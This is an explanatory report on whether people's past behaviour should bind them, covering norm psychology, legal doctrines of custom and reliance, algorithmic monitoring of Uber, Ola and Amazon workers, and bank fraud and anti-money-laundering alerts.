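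Tworek and Cimpian (2016) argue that people mistake usual behavior for required behavior because of how they explain regularities. Asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day, we tend to cite something about roses, such as their beauty, and overlook history or marketing. If roses are given because of what they are like, then giving them seems right. Five studies with 629 children and adults supported this account. The same bias could affect how a manager reads a log. If Petra opens 40 files a day, the manager could easily assume that her job requires 40, when the real reason may be that she shares the work with a colleague who is about to go on leave.

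Heyes's more general explanation is that people learn norms with the same mental processes they use to learn about everything else. In some studies in the review, people rated faces or pieces of music and then found out whether others agreed with them. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. People can tell a rule from a mere regularity by the age of three to five, but they still let one influence the other.

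### How much a habit reveals about a rule

If many people do something openly and nobody objects, it is probably allowed. Alerts for unusual behavior rely on a much weaker inference, that uncommon behavior is forbidden. Endress and Ahmed (2022), in *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences*, give the example of two things that people rarely do at the dinner table: picking their nose and singing the Champagne Aria from *Don Giovanni*. Only the first is prohibited, and someone couldn't work out which just by observing a lot of dinners.

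It also matters how many people have the habit. Endress and Ahmed asked 144 participants to read about Noah, a traveler who spends ten days in each of several imaginary cities. In one version of a story, Noah sees the same woman at the bus stop every day, always wearing sunglasses. In the other, he sees a different woman in sunglasses each day, so he sees sunglasses ten times in both versions.

| Participants' answers | One person, ten times | Ten people, once each |
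|---|---|---|
| Other people in the city are likely to do this | 45% | 71% |
| People in the city would find it acceptable | 62% | 72% |
| I find it acceptable myself | 61% | 64% |

Participants were more willing to infer a local norm from ten people than from one person's routine. Their own moral views changed much less, and mainly for neutral behavior like wearing sunglasses.

The researchers also gave a mathematical reason why this is sensible. Suppose Noah is deciding whether a behavior is typical of a city or whether the people he saw were exceptions. Let *α* be the chance that someone does it if it's typical, *β* the lower chance if it isn't, *ε* the share of exceptional people in the city, and *T* the number of different people Noah saw doing it. The evidence favors "typical" by a factor of

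1 / ((1 − *ε*) *β*/*α* + *ε*)^*T*

If *α* is 0.8, *β* is 0.4 and *ε* is 0.1, each new person multiplies the odds by about 1.8. Ten people multiply them by nearly 400, but one person seen ten times multiplies them by only about 1.8, because people in the model are assumed to be consistent. Once Noah knows that a woman wears sunglasses, he learns nothing new about the city by seeing her in them again.

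A personal baseline records only what one person has done repeatedly. Months of an employee's logs can predict her behavior well and still be very poor evidence of what her workplace expects. A peer baseline is better evidence because it records what many people do. But it is mostly evidence of what is allowed, and it can't show that anything else is forbidden.

### Do people punish departures as such?

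If people equated common with right, they would punish unusual behavior even when it was good. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gained 10 points if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 20 points and the cooperator lost 10. After each round, participants could spend up to three of their own points to take ten times as many from their partner.

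The partners were actually a computer program that cooperated 60% of the time with some participants and 40% with others. The researchers told participants in advance what most partners would do. Two experiments, with 544 and 495 participants, had similar results. People who had cooperated were more likely to punish a defector when most partners cooperated, which suggests that deviating from the majority made defection look worse. An earlier study by Li and others found the same for hypothetical levels of cooperation.

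But if people punished deviation for its own sake, defectors should have punished cooperators when most partners defected, and they rarely did. People punished cooperators more often when most people cooperated, the opposite of what we would expect if they wanted conformity. Philippsen and colleagues conclude that people mainly punish defection and adjust the punishment somewhat to how common cooperation is.

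A 60% majority is a fairly weak norm, so the experiments might understate the pressure to conform in an office where everyone does the same thing. They may also overstate how much people like to punish, since Heyes notes that people outside the laboratory seldom pay to punish someone for wronging a third party when nobody is watching. Still, the result is encouraging, because people who could see both whether a partner had harmed them and whether the partner was unusual cared much more about the harm. A manager who receives an alert sees only that Petra was unusual, and would have to find out separately whether she had harmed anyone.

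### Acting out of character

All of these studies compare a person with a group, whereas a personal baseline compares Petra with her own past behavior. There seems to be little research on how people judge someone's harmless departures from their own habits.

The closest evidence comes from a short scenario in Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's *Norm Theory* (1986). Mr. Jones almost never picks up hitchhikers, and Mr. Smith often does. Each gives a man a ride and is robbed. Acting out of character made the robbery seem more avoidable, and nearly nine in ten respondents expected Jones to feel more regret. But about three quarters thought other people would criticize Smith more, even though he had acted as he usually did.

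This fits Hume's own view that an action reflects on a person only if it comes from something lasting in their character, so a single untypical act is weaker grounds for blame than a typical one. Similarly, the US federal sentencing guidelines for many years allowed a lighter sentence for some offenses that were "aberrant behavior", meaning a marked deviation from an otherwise law-abiding life.

People still notice unusual behavior. Endress and Ahmed point out that observers expect people to be consistent, so they look for an explanation when someone isn't. If Petra suddenly starts working on Sundays, her colleagues may well wonder why. But they can be surprised without blaming her, and the little evidence there is suggests that when people do blame someone, they blame bad habits more than departures from habit.

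### When past conduct does bind

A person's past can create obligations, and the law has worked out in some detail when it does.

In the simplest case, people are required to do something because they promised to, and a promise communicates that others may hold them to it. A habit only lets others predict what someone will do. Immanuel Kant's neighbors in Königsberg are said to have set their clocks by his afternoon walk. If he had stayed home one day, some clocks might have been wrong, but he would not have broken a commitment to his neighbors, because he had never invited them to rely on him.

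Sometimes a person's past conduct leads others to rely on it. Suppose a lease requires rent on the first of the month, but for two years the landlord has accepted it on the tenth without complaint. In many common-law jurisdictions, the landlord can't suddenly evict the tenant for paying on the tenth, because the tenant reasonably relied on the landlord's tolerance. The landlord can usually go back to the original date by giving reasonable notice. The landlord's past conduct is binding only because of its effect on the tenant, and only until the tenant has been able to adjust.

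Businesses that trade with each other repeatedly may also be bound by a **course of dealing**. The Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted for most commercial sales, defines this as earlier conduct between the parties that establishes "a common basis of understanding" for interpreting what they say and do. The express terms of their agreement take priority over any earlier conduct that conflicts with them. English courts also look for frequent and consistent dealings. In *Henry Kendall v Lillico* (1969), a buyer had received more than a hundred notes over three years with the same conditions printed on them, and those conditions became part of the contract. In *Hollier v Rambler Motors* (1972), a customer had used a garage three or four times in five years, and the Court of Appeal held that this was not enough.

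The nearest doctrine to Petra's situation is **custom and practice** in employment law. English courts have traditionally required a custom to be reasonable, certain and "notorious" (well known). US labor arbitrators often quote a 1954 Celanese Corporation decision, which required a past practice to be unequivocal, clearly stated and acted upon, and recognizable over a reasonable period as an established practice that both sides had accepted. These doctrines often work in the employee's favor. In *Park Cakes v Shumba* (2013), employees argued that their employer had paid generous redundancy terms so regularly that it was now obliged to keep doing so. The Court of Appeal said this depended on what the employer's conduct would reasonably have communicated to its staff.

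The doctrines differ, but their conditions can be grouped under mutual knowledge, acceptance and reliance. A silently logged baseline does badly on all three.

Petra's limit isn't mutual knowledge. She may know that her employer monitors her, but she doesn't know her averages or where the threshold is. With a rolling baseline, the limit changes every day, so she could hardly find it out, and it is hardly "certain" either. The best legal argument on the other side is *Sagar v Ridehalgh* (1931), in which a Lancashire weaver was bound by his mill's practice of deducting pay for bad work, whether or not he knew about it. But that practice had existed for decades and applied to every weaver there, so he could have learned of it by asking a colleague. Petra couldn't learn her averages that way, because her colleagues don't know them.

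An employee who signs a monitoring policy accepts that the employer will keep a log, but doesn't agree to keep behaving in the way the log records. Continuing to work without complaint isn't necessarily agreement either. In *Abrahall v Nottingham City Council* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that council employees had not agreed to a freeze on pay progression by continuing to work after it began.

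The software compares Petra's activity with her past behavior, but her employer doesn't rely on her opening 40 files tomorrow. But if a warehouse depends on her to approve orders at nine each morning, and she knows it, she may owe the warehouse some notice before she changes her hours. That obligation would come from the warehouse's reliance and would exist even if nobody had logged her sign-ins.

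An employee could also use the same records against the employer. If they show that staff have worked from abroad for years and that managers knew and never objected, the employee might argue that the employer had accepted the practice. This argument wouldn't always succeed, but there is better evidence of mutual knowledge for it than for the argument against Petra.

### The defense that a deviation is only evidence

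Most institutions that use baselines would deny that people have a duty to be consistent. They would say that a deviation is evidence that someone may have broken a real rule, such as the rule against stealing company data.

Reasoning from past behavior is not wrong in principle, and courts do it too. Rule 406 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence allows evidence of a person's habit to prove that they acted the same way on a particular occasion. If a driver always stopped at a certain crossing, that is some reason to think he stopped there on the day of the accident. But his duty to stop comes from traffic law, and he would have had it even if he had never stopped there before.

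Because misconduct is rare, a deviation can be evidence of it even though the person is probably innocent, as most of the flagged employees were in the earlier example. An employer who relies on this defense therefore has to look for evidence of the breach itself.

The defense succeeds if the employer can name a rule that Petra may have broken, looks for evidence that she broke it, and drops the matter if it finds none. It fails if the employer accepts that she was preparing for an audit and was allowed to do so, but gives her a warning anyway. The employer then no longer suspects a breach, so the deviation can't be evidence of one.

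It is harder to say whether the defense covers a presumption, where the employer requires Petra to explain herself and penalizes her if she can't. Employees generally have some duty to answer reasonable questions about their work, whatever their habits are. If Petra refuses, her employer can object to the refusal. But if she honestly answers that she can't remember why she opened a file three months ago, a penalty would again be for the deviation alone, since nobody has shown that she broke a rule or withheld anything.

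An employer with a good reason to want predictable behavior can also supply the missing premise by telling staff that they must get approval before they sign in from abroad. Petra would then know the rule and could comply with it or object to it. Signing in from abroad without approval would break the rule even if she had done it every Sunday for years.

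## How are workers held to their own past behavior?

Employers monitor staff mainly for security and productivity. Security monitoring looks for unusual activity that may be theft or fraud, and productivity monitoring compares output with a target. Either can lead to someone losing their job, but the best-documented cases, unlike Petra's, rarely involve a comparison with the worker's own past behavior. Employers have mostly compared workers with fixed limits or their colleagues' output instead.

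### From a fraud flag to a closed account

Employers rarely publicize what happens to an employee after a security alert, so the clearest records come from lawsuits by ride-hailing drivers. The companies in those cases were looking for fraud rather than stolen files, but they used logged activity to penalize workers in a similar way.

Four drivers sued Uber after it closed their accounts. *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's summary of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's April 2023 ruling, describes how Uber's software checked drivers' activity against dozens of fraud-detection rules. According to Uber, two members of its risk team then had to examine other facts before confirming fraud. Uber told each driver that it had closed the account for fraudulent activity and that the decision was final, but it gave only one of the four any details. De Clercq, another law firm, reports that Uber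 accused some drivers of collecting cancellation fees by posing as both passenger and driver.

Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a company generally may not let software alone make a decision that seriously affects someone. The case therefore depended on what Uber's staff had contributed. According to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, a lower court had found their involvement meaningful, but the Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had asked the drivers for their side. *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a press release from Worker Info Exchange, which brought the case, quotes the court's finding that the human role was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing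 the account, and the court accepted that a person had really taken part in that decision.

Uber's stated process was to treat a flag as a clue for its risk team to investigate, but in effect it treated the flags on three of the drivers as offences. The court ruled on how Uber had made its decisions, not on whether anyone had committed fraud, so this doesn't show that the three drivers were innocent.

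Uber later had to explain the flags. According to the TechCrunch article *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023), one came from a rule that used the number of cancelled rides for which the driver received a fee, the number of rides he performed, and the ratio between the two over a given period. Uber flagged him because he had collected a disproportionate number of these fees in a short time.

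Suppose a driver completes 30 rides in a weekend and collects ten cancellation fees. He may be booking rides with himself, or he may be working outside nightclubs, where many passengers never turn up. The ratio of fees to rides is the same in both cases, so someone has to look at the individual bookings to tell which it is.

The driver also wanted to know what ratio would have been acceptable. Uber refused to tell him, arguing that this would make it "childishly easy" to commit fraud just below the limit, and an Amsterdam judge agreed. This is a reasonable argument, and the best security argument for keeping a threshold secret. But with the limit secret, an honest driver can't tell how close he is to losing his account, and an outsider can't tell whether the limit is fixed or depends on what other drivers do. The judge was less sympathetic to Uber about two other drivers, whom it had told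 nothing about their automated flags. The penalties for this had reached €584,000 by October 2023.

Drivers for Ola, a competitor of Uber, won a similar case on the same day in April. Ola kept a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile" for its drivers, and Worker Info Exchange says it used them when allocating work and fares. A driver with a bad score could therefore lose income without anyone accusing him of anything. According to WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *April 2023*, Ola had to disclose enough for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it.

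The legal scholar Ljubiša Metikoš criticizes these rulings in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time", 2023) because the court limited the right to an explanation to decisions made entirely by software. Often a person makes the final decision but relies heavily on an algorithm. An employer who adds a competent reviewer may therefore owe the worker less of an explanation, even if the reviewer nearly always follows the algorithm's score. Metikoš prefers the approach of Austria's regulator, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that was only partly automated.

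In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated decisions about drivers' accounts. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to the French regulator CNIL's statement *Automated decisions* (2026). The events date from 2018 to 2022, according to the Reuters report *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling). Uber had temporarily suspended drivers when its systems flagged them for taking unnecessary detours or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. Uber plans to appeal. It says that these suspensions were usually brief and that it never closed an account permanently without human review. But a driver suspended for taking a detour around a closed road would earn nothing from Uber until it lifted the suspension.

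### How Amazon sets the pace

Employers can monitor productivity without suspecting anyone of misconduct. The largest public collection of evidence about this monitoring is a December 2024 report on Amazon's warehouses by the majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees US labor policy. The staff conducted 135 interviews with workers and received more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from them. Workers who contact a Senate investigation may have had worse experiences than most, and Amazon supplied only 285 documents. The report is most reliable where it quotes Amazon's own records and letters.

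In 2020, Amazon described its "target performance expectations" to members of Congress. The committee considers these quotas by another name, though Amazon said in 2022, "It's a misconception that Amazon has quotas. We do not." Workers reported that Amazon expected them to pick as many as 450 items an hour, or to seal as many as 600 small packages, which allows six seconds for each package. Amazon also measures "takt time", the average number of seconds between scans. One worker had to keep his below 13 seconds even when he stretched, went to the bathroom or dealt with a broken machine.

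The source of these numbers is less clear. Amazon's documents mention the age and size of the building, the season, the number of workers available and the number of packages. A spreadsheet that a worker gave the committee compares each worker's output with goals from Amazon's corporate systems. Amazon may base these goals on workers' past output, but the committee's evidence doesn't establish whether it does or to what extent.

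Recorded output plays a much clearer role in discipline. Amazon told the committee that it compares each eligible worker's weekly performance with that of others doing the same job in the same building. The slowest 5% may face discipline, and repeated discipline leads to dismissal, although Amazon says it dismisses very few people this way. This peer baseline lets Amazon say truthfully that it has no "fixed quotas", but a worker must still reach a minimum speed, which depends on how fast everyone else works.

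In a building where 200 people pack boxes, ten of them are in the slowest 5% each week, even if all 200 start working 20% faster. If only luck separated the packers, each would have a 46% chance of being in that group at least once in 12 weeks.

According to an internal document from 2020, Amazon considered discipline only for workers who were among the slowest 5% and had also worked at half the expected rate or less. The second condition adds a fixed limit to the comparison with peers, so nobody would be at risk in a week when everyone worked at more than half the expected rate. The committee doesn't know whether Amazon still applies this condition. Without it, some workers would always be candidates for discipline, however well everyone worked.

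Comparing workers within one building, which employers often defend as fair, removes differences between old and new warehouses but not between tasks. A packer near St. Louis had 37 seconds to complete a box, whether it held one item or 30. Someone who happened to get several large orders would look slow next to a colleague who got small ones.

A few workers also described being held to something closer to a personal baseline. One said that when people reached their target, managers would "push you to beat your best number". The committee found no bonuses or promotions for working faster, so a worker has good reason not to set a personal record.

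### A written warning for 34 minutes

The committee obtained a record that shows how Amazon uses activity logs to penalize workers. On December 22, 2023, a warehouse worker accumulated 48 minutes of "unknown idle time" between 7:30 a.m. and 12:10 p.m. Amazon defines this as a total of at least 30 minutes during which a worker is either not logged on without a valid reason or logged on but inactive.

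A manager then held what Amazon calls a "seek to understand" conversation. The worker said they had needed the bathroom several times. The manager checked that the bathroom had been open and exempted 14 minutes for walking there and back, in a building of about a million square feet. That left 34 minutes, and the worker received a first written warning. Another worker told the committee that a written warning can quickly lead to a final one, and then to dismissal.

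Amazon presumed that the idle time was a violation and warned the worker for the part that the explanation didn't cover. Idle time is harder to explain later, and in two cases in the same records, more than ten days passed before a manager told the worker about the consequences. Some workers now carry a notebook or use a timer so they can say where they were.

The 30-minute threshold is a fixed limit, so it made no difference how often this worker usually needed the bathroom.

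### The French case

The French data protection authority, CNIL, examined similar measures at Amazon France Logistique, where warehouse workers carry scanners that record each item they handle. Line managers could see the resulting indicators for each employee in real time, according to the law firm BCLP. CNIL fined the company €32 million in December 2023. EDPB's *Employee monitoring* (2024), an official summary, lists three indicators that CNIL considered illegal because they monitored employees excessively. Amazon appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, which accepted all three indicators in December 2025, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

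| Indicator | When it is triggered | Why the Council of State accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| "Stow Machine Gun" | A worker storing items scans one less than 1.25 seconds after the last | It helps find handling errors and doesn't set a working speed |
| Idle time | The scanner is inactive for ten minutes or more | It ignores shorter pauses and doesn't govern legal breaks |
| Latency under ten minutes | The scanner is inactive for one to ten minutes | It covers only the time just before and after breaks |

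The scanning-speed indicator flags people for working too fast, and the other two flag them for stopping. All three use fixed limits, which made them relatively easy to argue about. The judges could ask whether ten minutes is long enough to avoid flagging ordinary pauses, and a worker who knows the limit can ask the same. It would be much harder to judge whether the slowest 5% of a group is too slow, because the cutoff speed changes every week.

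CNIL and the Council of State reached opposite conclusions about the same definite numbers, so having a number didn't settle the matter. They disagreed mainly about how intrusive the monitoring was.

The court still upheld a fine of €15 million, mostly because Amazon had kept every worker's quality and productivity indicators for 31 days without showing that it needed them all for that long. Amazon also used the data to plan work and evaluate employees weekly, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. The ruling on how long Amazon kept the data may matter more for baselines than the ruling on the indicators themselves. An employer can enforce a fixed limit of ten minutes without any history, but to use a personal baseline that looks back 90 days, it must keep 90 days of records and, under the court's reasoning, would have to justify keeping them.

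### Output, stress and injuries

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), an OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms, found that 90% of US firms used software to manage workers, compared with 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. These figures include tools that give instructions or evaluate staff as well as tools that monitor them, so they don't show how many firms compare workers with a baseline. That share is probably much smaller.

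Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) reports that a 2025 research review by the psychologist Cornelius König found little evidence that monitoring improves performance, although he says managers hope it will raise efficiency, improve safety and identify the best performers. An earlier meta-analysis by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) found a correlation of about zero between electronic monitoring and performance, and of about 0.1 between monitoring and stress. The latter accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress between workers.

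Averages like these combine very different kinds of monitoring, and how employers use the results probably matters more than the measuring itself. An internal Amazon report from 2020 linked discipline for speed and errors to workers' "stress and fear of being terminated".

Amazon also has some evidence that showing people their speed makes them faster. Many of its workstations have games that advance as the worker completes tasks. According to guidance for managers, workers who use the games become 20% more productive over time than those who don't. However, people who choose to play may already be more eager to work fast.

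The evidence on injuries is more worrying. In 2020 Amazon began an internal study called Project Soteria, which examined two policies from the start of the pandemic: a pause in discipline for slow work, and more time off. According to the Senate committee, the study found that both reduced the risk of injury. The team asked to keep the policies, but senior leaders refused because they worried about productivity and late deliveries. So much else changed in warehouses in 2020 that it is hard to isolate the effect of either policy. Two years later, however, the team again found a connection between speed and injuries. Amazon had a second team audit the finding, and that team suggested that the cause was some workers' "frailty".

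Pausing the discipline led managers to write up fewer people for speed but more for behavior, attendance and safety, so removing one measure doesn't necessarily remove the pressure on workers.

A separate Amazon study estimated that a picker could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before the risk of lower-back injury rose, according to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. Several pickers told the Senate committee that Amazon expected 350 items an hour, or 3,150 over nine hours of work. If each item takes one of the movements the study counted, that is about 60% above the limit. Amazon never enforced the limit, and the committee reports that Amazon was worried about the effect on customers.

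Amazon rejects the committee's conclusions. It replied that over five years it had increased delivery speeds while reducing injury rates. But parcels can arrive sooner without anyone packing faster, for example because a warehouse is closer to the customer, so Amazon's figures are compatible with its own researchers' finding that people who work faster get hurt more. The figures also suggest that Amazon could slow the most strenuous jobs without giving up fast delivery.

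An employer could use monitoring for safety by flagging people who work too fast. The French scanning-speed indicator does something like this, although its purpose is to catch mistakes with stock.

### When a worker's pattern changes

A worker's record is least useful as a standard when the worker's condition has changed, for example after an injury. The St. Louis packer returned to full duty after a work injury during the busiest season. She was taking painkillers every few hours and was "nowhere near making rate", and managers spoke to her about it several times. Other workers told the committee that Amazon disciplined people who were slow because of an injury or disability.

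Personal and peer baselines each have problems when a worker is injured. Suppose a packer who usually handles 250 items an hour hurts her shoulder and can manage only 175. A personal baseline will show a 30% drop. A peer baseline may put her among the slowest 5%, even if she is doing well for someone with her injury. If her personal baseline is an average with a 30-day half-life, it will fall to about 212 after a month and continue toward 175, so her usual speed may look abnormal when she recovers.

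Her slower packing would not count toward a fixed limit on idle time, but every extra break would. Such a limit is particularly hard on people whose condition affects how often they need to stop. One worker told the committee that it was embarrassing to explain such a condition to managers, who suggested waiting for a scheduled break: "I was like, my pee does not have a schedule."

Absences create a different problem because time-tracking software has to distinguish approved leave from a failure to come to work. The committee found that Amazon dismissed some injured workers who were on approved medical leave, often because its time-tracking systems had failed. Workers can therefore lose their jobs even when they haven't departed from what was expected of them.

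These difficulties also arise outside warehouses. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a pharmacist, Lannie Duong, whose employer timed her calls and appointments and asked why she took so long. Many of her patients had chronic illnesses, and some needed an interpreter. Duong became depressed under the pressure and went on medical leave, and she says her employer ended her employment afterwards. Her account shows how a measure of one person's speed can actually measure how much help her patients need, though it doesn't establish that the timing data led to her dismissal.

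There is less evidence about pregnancy and caring duties. The committee listed Amazon's treatment of pregnant workers for further investigation under a US law that requires employers to reasonably accommodate pregnancy. A parent who has to take a call from a school would accumulate idle time just as someone with a bladder condition does, but there is little documentation of how employers handle such cases.

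Managers can make exceptions, as one did in the bathroom case by excusing 14 of the 48 minutes. But the worker usually has to ask, which can mean telling a supervisor about an illness or pregnancy they would rather keep private. Otherwise, they have to accept the warning or work through the pain.

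## What happens when a bank customer acts out of pattern?

Banks hold years of payment records for each customer, so they can compare people with their own past more easily than most employers can. They do this both to protect customers from theft and to detect crimes that customers themselves may be committing. If the card Petra uses for groceries is suddenly used to buy three phones in another country, a thief may have it. If $60,000 arrives in an account that normally receives only her salary, the bank has to consider whether she is laundering money.

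When Petra's card is used out of pattern, the deviation suggests that somebody else is paying. Her record protects her because a thief is unlikely to match it. The same record counts against her with the $60,000, because nobody doubts that the account holder is Petra.

Banks also get much better feedback about stolen cards than about money laundering. A bank that blocks a payment can text Petra, who will usually reply within minutes to say whether she made it. Customers' replies constantly correct the fraud software. If the bank reports Petra for possible money laundering, it can't tell her about the report. It rarely learns much from the authorities either. According to the American Bankers Association, a bank that files a report typically "hears nothing more". A bank can therefore report innocent people for years without finding out.

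### How software scores a payment

When Petra pays by card, software has less than a second to estimate how likely it is that someone else is paying.

| Evidence | What raises the score | A possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spending history | An amount, type of shop or time of day unlike earlier payments | Petra is buying a sofa |
| Location | A country that is new for her, or too far from her last payment | She is visiting her sister |
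| Device | An unfamiliar phone or browser | She has a new phone |
| Typing pattern | Unusual timing in how she presses and releases keys | She has hurt her wrist |

Most fraud-detection software learns from past payments that customers reported as fraud. Suppose one payment in 2,000 is fraudulent, a new country is ten times as common among fraudulent payments as among genuine ones, and a new type of shop is three times as common. If these signs are independent, a payment with both has about a 1.5% chance of being fraudulent. Suppose the customer's phone is also in the same town as the shop, which is a tenth as common among fraudulent payments as among genuine ones. The estimate then falls to about 0.15%.

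The bank then has to choose a threshold. Let *p* be the probability of fraud, *L* the bank's loss if it lets a fraudulent payment through, and *c* its cost if it blocks a genuine one. Blocking is cheaper for the bank, on average, when

*p* > *c* / (*L* + *c*)

For a €600 payment and a *c* of €15, the threshold is about 2.4%. Among payments at that threshold, the bank blocks about 40 genuine ones for each fraudulent one and still saves money. The €15 might cover a phone call and the risk that Petra changes banks, but it doesn't include what she loses if she can't pay for a hotel room at midnight.

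Better use of a customer's history can reduce false alarms. Roy Wedge and colleagues at MIT (2018) tested software that automatically computed many more measures of how each card was normally used. On about 1.8 million payments from a large bank, it produced 54% fewer false alarms than the bank's existing approach. Published national figures on false alarms are scarce. The research firm Javelin estimated in 2015 that about 15% of US cardholders had had a payment wrongly declined in the previous year, but that figure is old.

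Blocking payments prevents a lot of fraud. According to the trade association UK Finance, British banks stopped £1.45 billion of unauthorized fraud in 2024, while £722 million got through. There is no comparable total for the genuine payments that banks blocked.

### The European approach to unusual payments

EU technical standards that have applied since 2019 require payment companies to monitor transactions for fraud, taking into account what is "typical of the payment service user". They also require a second proof of identity for most online payments. A company may skip the second proof for a low-risk payment if it finds nothing abnormal in the customer's spending, behavior, device information or location, and if its overall fraud rate is low enough. For cards, that rate can't exceed 0.13% for payments up to €100, or 0.01% for payments up to €500.

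An unusual payment may therefore cost Petra only the time it takes to enter a code, which makes this a fairly mild presumption.

EU legislators also provisionally agreed in November 2025 on a Payment Services Regulation that would make companies with inadequate fraud prevention cover customers' losses. That should help people whom criminals trick into sending money, but it will also raise *L* for those payments, which lowers the threshold and gives banks a reason to block more genuine ones. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have also had to offer instant transfers that arrive within ten seconds, which leaves no time for a person to review an alert before the money goes.

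### The "reasonable explanation" clause

Under the US rule on money laundering, 31 CFR 1020.320 (eCFR, *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*), a bank must file a suspicious-activity report on certain transactions of $5,000 or more. One ground for a report is that the transaction isn't of a kind that "the particular customer would normally be expected" to make. This ground applies only if the bank also "knows of no reasonable explanation" after examining the available facts, including the transaction's background and possible purpose.

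Under this rule, an unusual transaction is therefore reportable unless the bank knows of an explanation for it, even if there is no evidence of a particular crime. If Petra's $60,000 comes from a house sale and a lawyer's name appears on the transfer, the bank can probably explain it. If her sister is repaying an old family loan, the explanation may be just as good, but the bank's records won't show it.

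FinCEN, the Treasury bureau responsible for the rule, defended this approach in *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations; Requirement To Report Suspicious Transactions* (1996). Some banks had objected to reporting transactions they couldn't definitively link to wrongdoing. FinCEN replied that money laundering consists of apparently lawful steps, such as opening accounts and wiring funds, and that a skilled launderer spreads them across several banks so that none sees the whole scheme. This is a strong argument for reporting some unexplained transactions, though it doesn't show that most such transactions are criminal.

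The phrase "the particular customer" seems to describe a personal baseline. FinCEN's draft also mentioned "class of customer", but FinCEN deleted those words after critics warned that banks would end up comparing groups by personal characteristics. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, from the manual that US bank examiners use, nevertheless describes monitoring software that compares customers with their own history or with a peer group. It warns that history alone can mislead, because an account's activity may have been unusual from the start. For instance, a check-cashing business normally withdraws cash to pay its customers, so one that has always deposited large amounts of cash would look normal only when compared with its own history.

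Under the manual, an alert isn't yet a suspicion. The manual lists inheritances, gifts and property sales as legitimate reasons for unusual activity, and the 30-day filing deadline doesn't start until a review has found the transaction suspicious. The bank doesn't have to confirm that a crime occurred, since that is law enforcement's job. If everyone follows this design, the bank looks into each alert and reports deviations it can't explain, and investigators treat the report as a lead.

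Current EU law similarly requires banks to examine transactions that follow an unusual pattern, but they have to report them only if they know, suspect or have reasonable grounds to suspect that the money is linked to crime. Under that wording, an unexplained deviation may provide those grounds but doesn't automatically do so. The Netherlands has gone further by requiring institutions to report "unusual" transactions, and a government unit then decides which are suspicious. From 2027, a new EU regulation will require Dutch institutions to make that judgment themselves, according to Projective Group's *EU-AML Framework alert* (2025).

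### Secrecy and the missing explanation

The same US rule forbids a bank to reveal that a report exists. This is reasonable, since a launderer who learns of a report can move the money or destroy evidence. But Petra may be the only person who can explain the transfer, and a bank afraid of revealing a report may not ask her. It then knows of no reasonable explanation, so it has to file a report.

The law never required banks to be that silent. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four other agencies in September, confirms that a bank may ask customers about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money. It may also tell them that it restricted or closed an account because of suspected fraud or other suspicious activity, as long as it doesn't reveal a suspicious activity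 report. Subject to Inquiry's *Talk to Your Customers* (2026) says banks can tell customers "likely more than some institutions have considered permissible". So Petra's bank could have asked about her sister's transfer.

The statement doesn't change the law, though, or require a bank to ask the customer for an explanation. A customer who never learns that a report exists can't correct it, even if the bank later discovers an innocent explanation.

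In 2006 Jayesh Shah, a businessman in Zimbabwe, told HSBC's private bank in London to transfer about $28 million to Geneva. HSBC suspected money laundering, reported him, and held the payment until the authorities consented. It also delayed some later payments and wouldn't give him the details when he asked why. Shah sued, saying that Zimbabwean authorities had heard of the suspicion and seized his investments when he couldn't explain it, costing him more than $300 million. The English High Court dismissed his claim in 2012 because HSBC's staff had genuinely suspected him. Under English law, suspicion requires only a possibility that is "more than fanciful", so the court didn't have to decide whether he had laundered any money.

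### What happens to the reports

In 1996 FinCEN expected banks to file about 15,000 suspicious activity reports a year. Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed more than 2.19 million in 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). That is about 146 times the number FinCEN expected. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) puts the total at 4.8 million, including reports from casinos, money transmitters and other businesses, up from 4.3 million three years earlier.

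Three sources give some idea of how many alerts and reports lead to further action. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a US banking trade group, covers 2017. FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026) and PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025*, which summarizes Germany's official figures, cover more recent reports.

| Where | Starting number | What followed | Share |
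|---|---|---|---|
| US banks surveyed, 2017 | About 16 million alerts | Over 640,000 suspicious-activity reports | About 4% |
| US banks that tracked inquiries, 2017 | Suspicious-activity reports | Follow-up from law enforcement | Median of 4% |
| Netherlands, 2025 | Over 3 million unusual transactions | 92,043 declared suspicious | About 3% |
| Germany, 2025 | 41,743 responses from prosecutors | 1,669 indictments, judgments and similar outcomes | 4% |

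Together, the two US rows suggest that about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry that the bank knew of. This estimate is rough because one report can combine several alerts, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. The trade group also wants lighter rules. But low shares are to be expected when a crime is rare among the transactions that banks monitor.

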